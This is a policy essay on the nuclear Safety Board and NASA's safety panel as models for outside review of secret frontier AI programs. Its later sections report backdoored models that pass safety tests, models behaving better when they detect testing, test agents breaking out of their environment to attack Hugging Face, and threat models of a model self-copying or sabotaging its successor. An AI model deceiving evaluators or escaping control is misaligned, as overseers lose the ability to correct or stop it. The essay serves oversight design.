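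If the Board's account of the briefing is right, the two sides mostly agreed about what an accident could do but disagreed about whether existing and planned precautions were enough. The law leaves that judgment to the Secretary. The procedure still made public the Board's argument, the department's answer and the chairman's dissent, which is far more than a JASON sponsor has to do. It also gave the Board grounds to follow up. In October 2023 the Board used its binding power to require a yearly report on safety upgrades at the tritium facilities. The 2026 report was due on April 4, and the department missed the deadline. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-2, Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities* (2019) still lists the matter as open.

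### Recommendations the department accepted

An early Board recommendation changed how the department supervises its contractors. These companies do most of the work at weapons sites, and federal employees called facility representatives monitor them. In 1992 the Board recommended that the department strengthen the facility representative program. The department agreed and issued a standard for the representatives' training and qualifications in 1993.

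The value of the Board's own inspectors became clear when federal funding lapsed in the fall of 2025. They worked throughout the lapse, while the NNSA sent most of its federal staff home and its contractors kept working. Six of the NNSA's seven field offices eventually had facility representatives performing some duties, but Lee (2026), the Board's remaining member, told the Secretary of Energy that some contractors had done significant work with little daily federal oversight.

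The Board has also changed projects by confirming insiders' warnings. In 2010 and 2011, whistleblowers warned that the design of a waste treatment plant at Hanford was unsafe. Malone reports that the Board's technical staff verified the warnings and that the Energy Department changed the design. Two contractors later paid $125 million to settle the Justice Department's claims, which they denied. Someone who reported a dangerous AI model would likewise need reviewers who could check the technical claims.

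The department may accept a recommendation and still not finish carrying it out. It accepted a 2020 recommendation to clarify its nuclear safety requirements, and experts from industry, the department and the Board helped draft the main new order. The order was due in December 2024, but in May 2025 the department told the Board that it could not estimate when the order would be ready.

### Publishing from secret sites

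The Board's resident inspectors write weekly reports, and its engineers write monthly reports on sites without resident inspectors. The Board has normally posted both online. Most entries are short and dry. For example, DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for May 15 describes workers who blocked off a ventilation duct in the plutonium building without telling the operations center. The center's staff therefore did not take the required precautions until the next day, when they discovered the omission and declared a safety violation. Two weeks later, DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) noted that the NNSA's local office was only about 75 percent staffed and expected to lose more people, many of them in safety oversight.

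These reports reveal a good deal about how carefully people work at Los Alamos, but nothing about how to build a bomb. An AI board could likewise report that a laboratory had switched off a monitoring system for two days, or had skipped a required test before giving a model network access, without disclosing what the model could do.

However, the Board does not make the final decision on what it may publish. In December 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it withdrew many documents that officials had already cleared for release. DNFSB (2001) explained that the Atomic Energy Act makes the Energy Secretary responsible for deciding whether such information is safe to publish, so the Energy Department had to review the documents again. The Board continued to post a list of new documents, so people could still see what to request.

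### Fights over access

The present dispute over access began in May 2018, when the department issued Order 140.1, its instructions to employees and contractors on dealing with the Board. The order defined public health and safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which excluded everyone who worked inside. It also allowed officials to withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made.

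The Board was poorly placed to resist. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed that the White House abolish it. Two outside assessments in 2018 found that hostility among the Board's members was damaging the whole agency. GAO reports that employees gave the Board an overall engagement and satisfaction score of about 39 out of 100 for 2017. The score had recovered to 70 by 2024.

Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, when it added worker safety to the Board's stated mission and replaced its right to "ready" access with the present, stronger wording. The department revised its order in 2020, but in October of that year GAO found that the agencies still had not clarified their roles. At Congress's direction, they signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 that covered access to facilities, people and information. They signed a supplementary agreement in May, and relations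 improved for a few years.

### The missing members

The Board has not had all five members since 2017. It first lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in July 2024. It lost its quorum again on January 31, 2025, when Connery, by then the chair, left. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, finished a second term on October 18, 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee, a radiation safety specialist whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member.

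Congress unintentionally contributed to this. In 2019, to remove members who could not work together, it generally barred members from staying on after their terms expired. They may stay if leaving would cost the Board its quorum, but that exception does not apply once the quorum is already lost, so Summers had to leave when his term expired, and Lee would too. Unless the Senate confirms someone first, the Board will have no members after October 2027.

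Filling a seat is slow. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation, and because a term starts when the previous one ends, Lee had lost nearly two of the five years before being sworn in. The law gives the President 180 days after a term expires to nominate a replacement or send the Senate Armed Services Committee an explanation and a plan.

In the fall of 2025, the White House told the Seattle Times that it was interviewing candidates. That November, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) found that no nomination had reached the Senate. A year later, the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the White House for failing to nominate enough people.

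The President requested $45 million for the Board for fiscal year 2027, up from the $42 million Congress gave it for 2026. In October 2025, Summers said that the Board had avoided forced layoffs and was hiring, and that about 300 people had applied for two inspector jobs, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication. An administration could quietly weaken the Board by leaving seats empty, without firing anyone or cutting its budget. But neglect is an equally good explanation for the empty seats, since Biden also let the quorum lapse.

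### The July letter

Lee (2026) told Congress on January 6 that the Secretary had not formally denied the Board anything in the previous six months, but that answers were late. During one delay, the Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists experiment on plutonium without setting off a nuclear explosion. In the meantime, the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from the department's rules on fire suppression and worker safety, even though the NNSA's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justified.

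The department first denied a Board request outright on January 28. By July 10, when Lee (2026) wrote to Congress again, it had issued eight denials and left many other requests unanswered. Lee calls the Board's difficulties "the most significant in its history." Five of the eight denials concerned the Nevada site, where the Board has no resident inspectors and relies heavily on documents and meetings.

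The department gave several reasons, some based on a March 10 memorandum from its senior leaders. It stopped sending the Board weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant because they contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information, and it gave a similar reason for keeping the Board's staff out of planning meetings about repairs and new buildings. It limited a regular safety call to the NNSA and its contractors. It redacted anything in reports and schedules from Nevada that did not concern a defense nuclear facility, and it withheld a schedule of plutonium experiments because the document went beyond the Board's mission. The Board had attended some of these meetings for a decade. The department cited only an "internal review" for excluding the Board from another set of meetings about the same experiments.

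Some of this is defensible, since people do speak less freely in front of an outside inspector and the Nevada site does plenty of work unrelated to the Board. But the Board's staff are cleared federal employees whose job is to give advice before officials commit themselves. Keeping drafts from them is very different from keeping drafts from the public, and the law's two grounds for denying a person access do not include an unfinished decision. Lee also points out that the redactions remove information the staff need to judge conditions at facilities clearly within the Board's jurisdiction.

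The department's position is weakest on two building projects at Pantex, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. It had permanently exempted both from basic nuclear safety requirements. When the Board asked for the technical reviews behind those exemptions, the NNSA replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes." The department had already approved the exemptions, so it could hardly claim to be still deliberating.

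Another dispute at Pantex concerns the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons. Stray electricity entering a weapon could be extremely dangerous to the people around it. The Board's staff met with the NNSA and the contractors about the testers in January and February. On March 11, the NNSA paused its help with the review while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject. Four months later, the NNSA had not announced a conclusion.

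The exclusion for the safety of atomic weapons gives the NNSA's position some support, since the testers check weapon parts. I think the Board would have the better argument if the exclusion were not worded so vaguely, because the plant's own safety plan relies on the testers to protect its workers, and worker safety is plainly the Board's responsibility.

An AI program could label even more of its work "pre-decisional," because every training run is a plan until someone starts it. By the time the run counts as a decision, the model may already exist. A statute for an AI board should therefore give reviewers an explicit right to see drafts, test plans and internal disagreements.

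By the time of the July letter, the Secretary had not answered Lee's April request for a way to settle these problems. Later that month, while the NNSA was also withholding JASON's plutonium summary, the Board announced that it had stopped posting inspectors' weekly reports, monthly site reports and other technical documents. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) quotes the Board as saying that it was working with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information.

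Some findings have come out since then. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reported on August 1 that the Board had warned Congress about a June fire in a sealed box used to handle plutonium. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. In October, *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) cited a September staff report on a nuclear waste site in New Mexico, so at least some site reports were reaching the public again.

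Access does not seem to have recovered as well. On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) wrote in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

### What one member can do

If the Board loses its quorum, the law lets the chairperson exercise most of its powers for a year, but the chairperson needs another member's agreement to make a recommendation or open an investigation. Summers and Lee could have made recommendations together in 2025, after a 30-day wait, but they did not. The Board's last recommendation, in January 2024, concerned accidents involving trucks that carry radioactive material around Los Alamos. Summers's departure left Lee as the only member, so the Board seems to have lost the power to make recommendations in October 2025, three months before the year ended.

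GAO concluded that after the year ended, the Board could offer essentially only nonbinding advice. Board officials also told GAO that the Board would be unable to hold hearings, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold them. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements. The Board has continued to issue these requirements in 2026, but it is unclear whether they still bind the Secretary, who has ignored several of them.

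The staff's inspectors still walk through the plants, and its engineers review designs and write to the department. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes an October 2025 report that criticized the safety analysis for the Los Alamos plutonium building because parts of it relied on assumptions nobody could verify. The Board urged the department to consider giving priority to safety upgrades there as the building takes on more work.

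The Board's empty seats probably made some difference to how the department treated it, although department officials told GAO in 2025 that the number of members did not affect their daily dealings with the Board. A Board official had warned GAO that the department might take an incomplete board less seriously. The first formal denials came in the last days of the one-year grace period, and more followed after it ended. The timing could be a coincidence, because the department was also rewriting its safety rules and trying to speed up weapons production.

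There is no good evidence yet that the plants have become more dangerous as a result. Allison Bawden, another GAO director, said in the fall of 2025 that GAO had seen no sign of this, though she thought the worry was rational. The Los Alamos fires began before the latest loss of quorum, and a board with five members might not have prevented any of them. But serious nuclear accidents are rare, so a decline in safety could go unnoticed for years.

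### Copying the Board for AI

The Board's members are well protected from ordinary conflicts of interest. They have no stake in the department's contracts and do not help run its programs, unlike the Joint Committee, which in effect did. But the President, who is ultimately responsible for the weapons program, can disable the Board by not nominating members. An AI statute could reduce this risk by letting members stay after their terms end until their successors arrive, with a limit of perhaps two years so that a bad member cannot stay indefinitely. It could also let the board keep all its powers however few members remain.

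The Board has the strongest legal right of access of any body discussed so far, yet its access has been shrinking. When the department refuses a request, the Board's main remedy is to tell Congress, which may have other priorities. A better law would require a senior official to resolve unanswered requests. For instance, if an AI program's reviewers had waited two weeks for a document, the head of the agency could have to sign a refusal personally and send it, with reasons, to the congressional committees. The July letter shows how long officials can otherwise leave a request unanswered without refusing it.

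The Board's technical competence is the feature most worth copying. Its staff can spend years learning how one plant works, and they know enough to question a contractor's calculations. Many will have learned their trade in the industry they now inspect, as Lee did over two decades at Savannah River's national laboratory. An AI board would likewise have to recruit from the AI companies and persuade people to accept a government salary.

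The Secretary must answer the Board's recommendations in writing, which gives the Board more influence than JASON has, even when the Secretary rejects one. The written answers also give Congress and the public more to read than JASON or the Joint Committee usually provided. For a classified AI program, much of each answer would be secret, and someone other than the program's managers should decide what to remove from the public version.

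The Board's timetable would need to change the most. The draft, the Secretary's response with an extension, and the final decision can take 150 days even if everyone meets the deadlines, and the department then normally has a year to carry out whatever it accepts. That is reasonable for a building that will stand for fifty years, but an AI laboratory could train a model, find a serious problem and deploy it anyway in less time, so its reviewers would need answers within days.

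## An agency safety panel: NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has up to nine part-time members and no inspectors. The members are experienced outsiders who watch how NASA's managers make decisions about dangerous work. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* puts the panel's cost at about $700,000 a year, which is roughly a sixtieth of the Safety Board's budget.

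The best argument for such a panel is that technical disasters often begin with human failures, such as managers who are behind schedule and don't want to hear about a problem their engineers know about. Outsiders who have run risky operations themselves can recognize these failures even if they can't repeat the engineers' calculations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* as the foam that struck it did.

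A panel like this could be useful in AI, where even the developers often can't explain a model's behavior. Its members could attend a meeting about connecting a model to a network and notice that managers expected the safety team to prove the model dangerous, when the developers should have to prove it safe. NASA's panel also reports to Congress, so an Administrator who disliked a finding could not keep it from legislators.

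### From Apollo to the present charter

Congress created the panel in the NASA Authorization Act of 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire. At first its members advised only the Administrator and reviewed the safety studies and plans "referred to" them, according to the law as quoted in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1996).

The Administrator still appoints the members, who now serve six-year terms and choose their own chair. Under an earlier charter, which SpaceRef posted, they served two-year terms and the Administrator decided whether to reappoint them, so members who hoped to stay had a reason to avoid quarrels. Up to four members may be NASA employees, though the Columbia investigators noted that few had been in recent years. NASA also provides the staff, and one of its officials approves the agendas, as the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires. The Administrator can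 let the panel's charter lapse, but the panel exists by statute, so only Congress can abolish it.

The panel had been publishing annual reports for decades, but in 2005 Congress required it to send one each year to Congress as well as to the Administrator. Congress also told the panel to examine NASA's management and safety culture, and to check whether the agency was carrying out the Columbia investigators' recommendations.

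Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel visit NASA centers and contractors about four times a year and then hold a public meeting. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that they don't normally carry out specialized studies or detailed technical analyses. They talk to managers, engineers and astronauts, and in every conversation they ask how NASA discusses risk and settles disagreements about it. When an operation is going badly, they watch whether people who object get a respectful hearing. They are especially worried about "organizational silence," when employees can't or won't speak up about a problem.

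The panel numbers each formal recommendation and lists those still open in its annual report. In 2021, for example, it urged NASA to manage its separate moon programs as a whole. Three years later it praised the agency for putting them under a single office. In a 2022 law, Congress had also ordered NASA to create that office, so the panel deserves only part of the credit.

### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint sealed with rubber rings in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the seven people on board died. NASA had found damaged rings in joints of this type on only one of the shuttle's first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after that.

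The panel had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971. It had looked at the landing gear, tires, brakes, spare parts and booster rocket nozzles. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no sign that it had examined the design of the booster joint or the damage to it in flight. The Commission concluded that the panel's efforts were "not sufficiently specific and immediate" to prevent the accident.

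The panel does not deserve much of the blame. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, did not pass on what it knew. After a 1985 flight came back with badly damaged seals in another booster joint, Marshall formally listed the problem as a reason not to launch the next six missions but never told the shuttle program's senior managers. The Commission thought the panel's work was too broad for it to be expected to find every danger, and wanted NASA to set up a second panel devoted to shuttle operations.

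An AI panel that relied on managers' briefings could make the same mistake. It might spend a year studying the theft of model weights and never hear about a safety test that kept failing. Its members would need to see the program's raw incident records and have staff to read them. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality assurance, told the Commission that once someone assembled the seal data properly, the trend "jumps off the page." Nobody at Marshall had done so, and a part-time panel without analysts probably wouldn't have either.

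### Columbia and the resignations

The panel came closer to predicting the *Columbia* accident. In 1995 it complained that NASA was treating the shuttle as a mature vehicle, an attitude that "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." The Columbia investigators later found such complacency, according to a newspaper report quoted in the press digest *September 2003* (Cowing, 2003). In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the panel's former chairman, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety.

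But the panel had also reassured NASA. In 1996 it reviewed the agency's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor and concluded that streamlining the program had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that these "passing grades proved temporary." As the contract took effect, NASA lost much of its own engineering skill and dropped tens of thousands of required inspections. In 1999, another review team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk.

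The panel's warnings were correct but general. An Administrator could agree that complacency was dangerous without changing anything about the next launch. Blomberg said he was not worried about the next flight or two. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. A warning about the foam would have been much harder to ignore.

NASA may also have punished members who did speak up. Days after the accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants after the panel warned that the shuttle fleet needed more money. Some of those removed thought the agency wanted to silence them. NASA said it had wanted younger members with newer skills.

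On September 22, 2003, all nine members of the panel and its two consultants resigned. In a letter quoted in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), the chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would give the agency and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel." Congress and the Columbia investigators had criticized the panel's lack of influence, according to FlightGlobal. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reported that one member called leaving the "honorable thing" to do, but others complained that NASA had not taken their concerns seriously. One of them, Art Zygielbaum, said NASA was doing little to correct safety flaws on the International Space Station. Representative Ralph Hall thought the panel had done useful work but that its advice had "rarely been heeded."

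Both explanations are probably true. Advisers whom an agency ignores can do little except go public or resign, and the NASA panel's group resignation made national news. If the reviewers of a secret AI program resigned together, the public might never find out, and the program's managers would be free of their scrutiny.

NASA named a new panel that November. It could call on the NASA Engineering and Safety Center for technical help, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*. This partly made up for the panel's lack of analysts, although the center's staff worked for NASA.

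### Starliner

The more recent case of Boeing's Starliner allows a closer look at what the panel can achieve. Boeing built the capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Some of its thrusters, the small engines that steer it, failed on uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022. On June 5, 2024, Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers got four of them working again, and Starliner docked, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

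NASA's most serious accident category, a Type A mishap, covers an unexpected loss of controlled flight or more than $2 million in damage. In the Starliner case, the costs were about a hundred times that threshold. Yet NASA declared neither a mishap nor a "high-visibility close call," a serious event that falls short of a mishap. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman later wrote, in a letter published by NASASpaceflight, that concern for the program's reputation had influenced that decision. At first, the office that managed the Starliner contract investigated itself.

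NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely come home in the capsule. People yelled in meetings, and some participants felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In September NASA brought Starliner back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one for that direction. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

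The panel, which had observed NASA's discussions, published its first full assessment in early 2025. According to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, the panel disclosed another fault during the flight but commended NASA's handling of the mission. In February NASA set up an investigation team, which interviewed 66 people about how the agency had made its decisions. The team finished its report in November and recommended that NASA classify the flight as a Type A mishap.

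The panel's main public criticism came in December 2025, when Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said at a public meeting that NASA should have declared a mishap or close call soon after Starliner docked. He said the failure to do so had left people unsure who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide. Isaacman took over as Administrator that month. On February 19, 2026, he released a redacted version of the investigation team's 312-page report and accepted the Type A classification. NASA announced the panel's 2025 annual report six days later. In it, the panel recommended that NASA rewrite its rules to require a prompt declaration whenever an abnormal event affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

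These dates make it hard to credit the panel with the reclassification. The investigation team had finished its report before Precourt spoke, and Isaacman decided to accept its recommendation. According to NASA, Isaacman said when the panel's report came out that the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency. The panel may have affected the timing, since Isaacman mentioned in his letter that its members were about to brief Congress. Members may also have complained privately in 2024. But in public they praised NASA's handling of the mission and waited about a year and a half after the flight to say that the agency had misclassified it.

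The praise is especially awkward because the panel specializes in culture. Bringing the capsule back empty was a good decision, and reviewers can approve of a decision while disliking how an agency reached it. But the investigation team later conducted dozens of interviews and learned more about the shouting and mistrust than the panel had reported after watching NASA at work. An AI panel should have the power to order such an investigation, with interviewers who do not work for the program.

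The panel's most useful contribution is probably the proposed rule, which could keep a program's managers from deciding whether their own failure counts as a failure. The panel has also kept asking about the repairs. According to Spaceflight Now, a panel member reported at a public meeting in June 2026 that NASA and Boeing had resolved 22 of 28 in-flight anomalies and clarified who is responsible for what during missions. A standing panel can keep checking for years, whereas an investigation team usually breaks up when it finishes its report.

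### Taking safety decisions away from the program

The panel has also promoted the idea of an independent technical authority, which a secret AI program could adopt without any outsiders. The Columbia investigators recommended one in 2003. It would be a group of engineers who write the safety requirements and are the only people who can waive them. One of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The engineers would also decide which events count as abnormal and check whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

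After foam struck *Columbia*, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The shuttle program's managers refused, so the team had to argue that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have proved it. An independent authority could have declared the strike abnormal and insisted on a proper investigation.

The investigators borrowed the idea largely from the military. In the Naval Reactors program, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear engines, engineers control safety requirements separately from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. The program had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research and development center, checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, while commercial rockets failed 14.6 percent of the time.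 The rockets and missions differed, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. Both organizations do much classified work, which suggests that this kind of authority can operate in secret.

According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel said in its 2025 report that a technical authority must be independent of cost and schedule pressure and apply the same standards to every program. The authority also needs enough resources and the lasting support of the agency's leaders.

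Suppose a defense agency had promised commanders a new model by June, but its safety engineers had not finished testing whether the model could evade monitoring. The project's manager could ask to skip the test, but only the technical authority could agree, and it could refuse without losing any of its budget. The authority could also define an incident in advance. If any attempt by a model to get out of its test environment automatically counted as one, the manager could not dismiss the attempt as a glitch, the way NASA's managers in effect did with Starliner.

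NASA already had a technical authority when Starliner flew, so having one does not guarantee safety. The panel partly blames NASA's contracts, which had companies develop spacecraft for a fixed price and gave the agency less opportunity to examine the engineering. The investigation team likewise criticized NASA's "hands-off" approach. An agency that bought a classified model from a company would have the same problem unless the contract required the company to give the agency's safety engineers the training records and test results.

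A technical authority is also part of the agency, and its engineers would ultimately answer to the official who wanted the model, so it could not replace an outside reviewer. But it would give a small outside panel something manageable to check, such as how many waivers the authority had refused in the past year and what happened to the people who refused them.

### Working without an audience

The panel can't order NASA to do anything, and its charter doesn't require the agency to answer its recommendations. Most of its influence comes from publicity. Precourt's criticism, for example, soon reached general readers through stories such as Gizmodo's *Safety panel calls NASA out for downplaying the Boeing Starliner mess*. A classified program would have no public meetings for reporters to attend. Its panel could still write to the agency head and the congressional committees, but they could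 ignore it without embarrassment.

It is also unclear whether the panel has experience with classified work. Its charter does not mention security clearances or classified missions, and NASA does not seem to have said publicly whether the members hold clearances or have ever reviewed a classified mission. Some members are retired military officers who probably once held clearances, but they would still need permission to see a particular classified program. According to CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, a copy of the federal rules, NASA can run special access programs with the Administrator's written approval. The Administrator also appoints the panel members who might review such a program.

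The panel reviewed the space shuttle, which carried secret military payloads on some missions. On the first classified mission, in January 1985, hot gas leaked past seals in two booster joints of the same type as the one whose failure destroyed *Challenger* a year later. Reviewers could have investigated that danger without knowing about the payload, because the rocket was not secret. In a classified AI program, the model would be both secret and the source of the danger, so reviewers without clearances would have very little to examine.

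Secrecy might help in one respect, by protecting whistleblowers. In 2003 Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs a watchdog website, told the Huntsville Times that the panel could not accept confidential tips from whistleblowers because its records were public. A panel that met in secret could promise an AI engineer more privacy, as long as the program's managers didn't supply the panel's staff or keep its files.

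A panel with security clearances could also make some of its work public. NASA's panel publishes a numbered list of its open recommendations, and an AI panel could publish a similar list with the sensitive details removed. Readers might learn only that the agency had not acted on a two-year-old recommendation about testing. They could not judge whether the panel was right, but members of Congress would know what to ask about.

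NASA's panel does better than the other three bodies on disclosure, and it is probably the easiest to copy quickly. It is much weaker on independence. Congress could have someone other than the agency head appoint the members and could fund the panel separately, at a very small cost compared with the budget of a frontier AI program. Access would need a bigger change, because the panel's charter gives it no right to demand documents. NASA has let panel members into tense meetings, but a program with more to hide could stop inviting them.

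Former astronauts and military commanders know how people behave under pressure, and an AI panel would need members like that. It would also need a few members who had trained large models, because people in a calm, open and respectful meeting can still approve an inadequate test.

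## Whether outsiders could judge a frontier AI system

Reviewers with clearances and a legal right to every document could still fail because they did not understand the material. Skeptics expect this to happen with AI. The technology changes within months, few people understand the newest models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think requiring government approval for dangerous models is sound policy but worry that administrative procedure may be too slow. Even people who work in AI may lack the necessary understanding. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and JASON's 2017 forecast went wrong partly because its members deferred to the majority of AI researchers.

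Supporters of outside review answer that it takes less skill to check a safety claim than to build the model. A reviewer who could not train a frontier model can still ask whether the team ran the tests it promised, whether the version it tested is the version in use, and what happened to any engineer who objected.

The supporters are right about much of the work, but someone on the review team also needs recent experience with similar models to judge whether a test was hard enough. A hypothetical case helps show how much of a review would depend on such people.

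### A secret model for cyber operations

Suppose a defense agency secretly hires a contractor to train a model that can break into foreign computer networks. The agency plans to test the model on a closed network, let its own staff use it, and then use it against real targets on live networks. A small team of cleared outside reviewers has the right to see everything. Nobody has published an account of such a review, so the deadlines suggested here are estimates.

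The reviewers should start before training begins. They need to see the plan, including how much computing power the run will use, what data the model will learn from, which behavior training will reward, and how the contractor will guard the weights. From this they should judge whether the project could keep control of the model during training. Two weeks would be a reasonable time for this review, since there is no model to steal or lose yet.

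Once the run begins, the reviewers need the training records. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, explains why tests of the finished model are not enough. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Reviewers who saw only the finished cyber model could miss a flaw like this. If the training records showed that the model had earned rewards for faking break-ins, the reviewers would know what to look for later.

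Some dangers during training would need a response within minutes, which no outside body could provide. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a run by contacting one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Outside reviewers could test the arrangement by asking for a surprise drill, and could talk in private to anyone who had used it.

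At the testing stage, the reviewers have to find out what the model can do and how it is likely to behave afterward. They need to see the results of every test, including those the team abandoned, and to run the model themselves. The NSA would have better hacking tests than a small panel could write, so the reviewers could choose some of those, watch the testers repeat them, and add a few of their own.

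A good test result alone would be weak evidence of how a model will act on a real network. CNAS warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and tend to behave better when they do. Reviewers would have to weigh the result against the training records, logs from ordinary use, and tests that closely imitate real work. They would also need to be careful about penalizing the reasoning that models often write out before they act, which sometimes states an intention to cheat. If reviewers could reject a project for that statement alone, the developers would have a reason to train the model to stop writing it, which might hide the problem without fixing it.

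Tests of cyber models can also do harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the British government, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was ready to resume most of its evaluations around October 1.

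In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first sign of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Reviewers of the secret project should therefore examine the test network before the first risky test and receive the logs of any incident on the day it happens, but they could take several weeks to review the full results.

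Next, the agency's staff start using the model, perhaps to write software and prepare training data for its successor. CNAS compares the access of a model that helps build other models to that of a trusted insider. Even before the model is used outside the agency, it could plant hidden flaws in its successor or overlook problems when helping to evaluate it.

The reviewers would need to determine whether the model had gained more access than anyone had decided to give it. For that they would need a list of its permissions, logs of what it did, and private conversations with its daily users, who are likely to know which safeguards their colleagues switch off to save time. They would have to answer within days, because someone can change a permission in an afternoon. Hastings-Woodhouse would require fresh approval whenever the project gave a model more data, more computing power or access to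 another system.

Finally, the agency wants to connect the model to live networks. The reviewers must then judge whether the safeguards would hold if the model pursued the wrong goal. CNAS's main worries include a model copying itself to outside computers, where its operators would lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model that is working against its operators and tries to get past the controls. These exercises are especially useful to outsiders, who can judge the result without knowing the real model's goals. The reviewers would also need proof that the version going live was the one they had reviewed, and a demonstration that operators could cut it off.

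In a crisis, commanders might want a decision from the reviewers the same day. Reviewers who had followed the project from the start might be able to decide that quickly if they had already agreed on what they would accept, such as the use of one version of the model on a named set of networks for 30 days. The approval would lapse if the agency added a tool or another network. Incident logs would still have to reach the reviewers the same day, since the model would be acting on other people's computers.

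The reviewers would not decide whether the United States should attack a particular network. Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit a project's safety board to technical questions, but concedes that fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the board's members accept.

The skeptics' objection is strongest at the training and testing stages, where reviewers have to judge whether the model learned the wrong behavior from its rewards and whether testers got its best performance. Those judgments require people who have worked on recent frontier models. Good security engineers could answer most of the questions about permissions, monitoring and shutdown. A retired commander could probably tell whether tired operators on a night shift would use the off switch.

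### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how outsiders could check AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence people should place in the findings. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Auditors with black-box access can only ask a model questions and read its answers, while those with white-box access can examine its weights and inner workings. Gray-box access falls between the two.

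| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 |
| 2 | Months; gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
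| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

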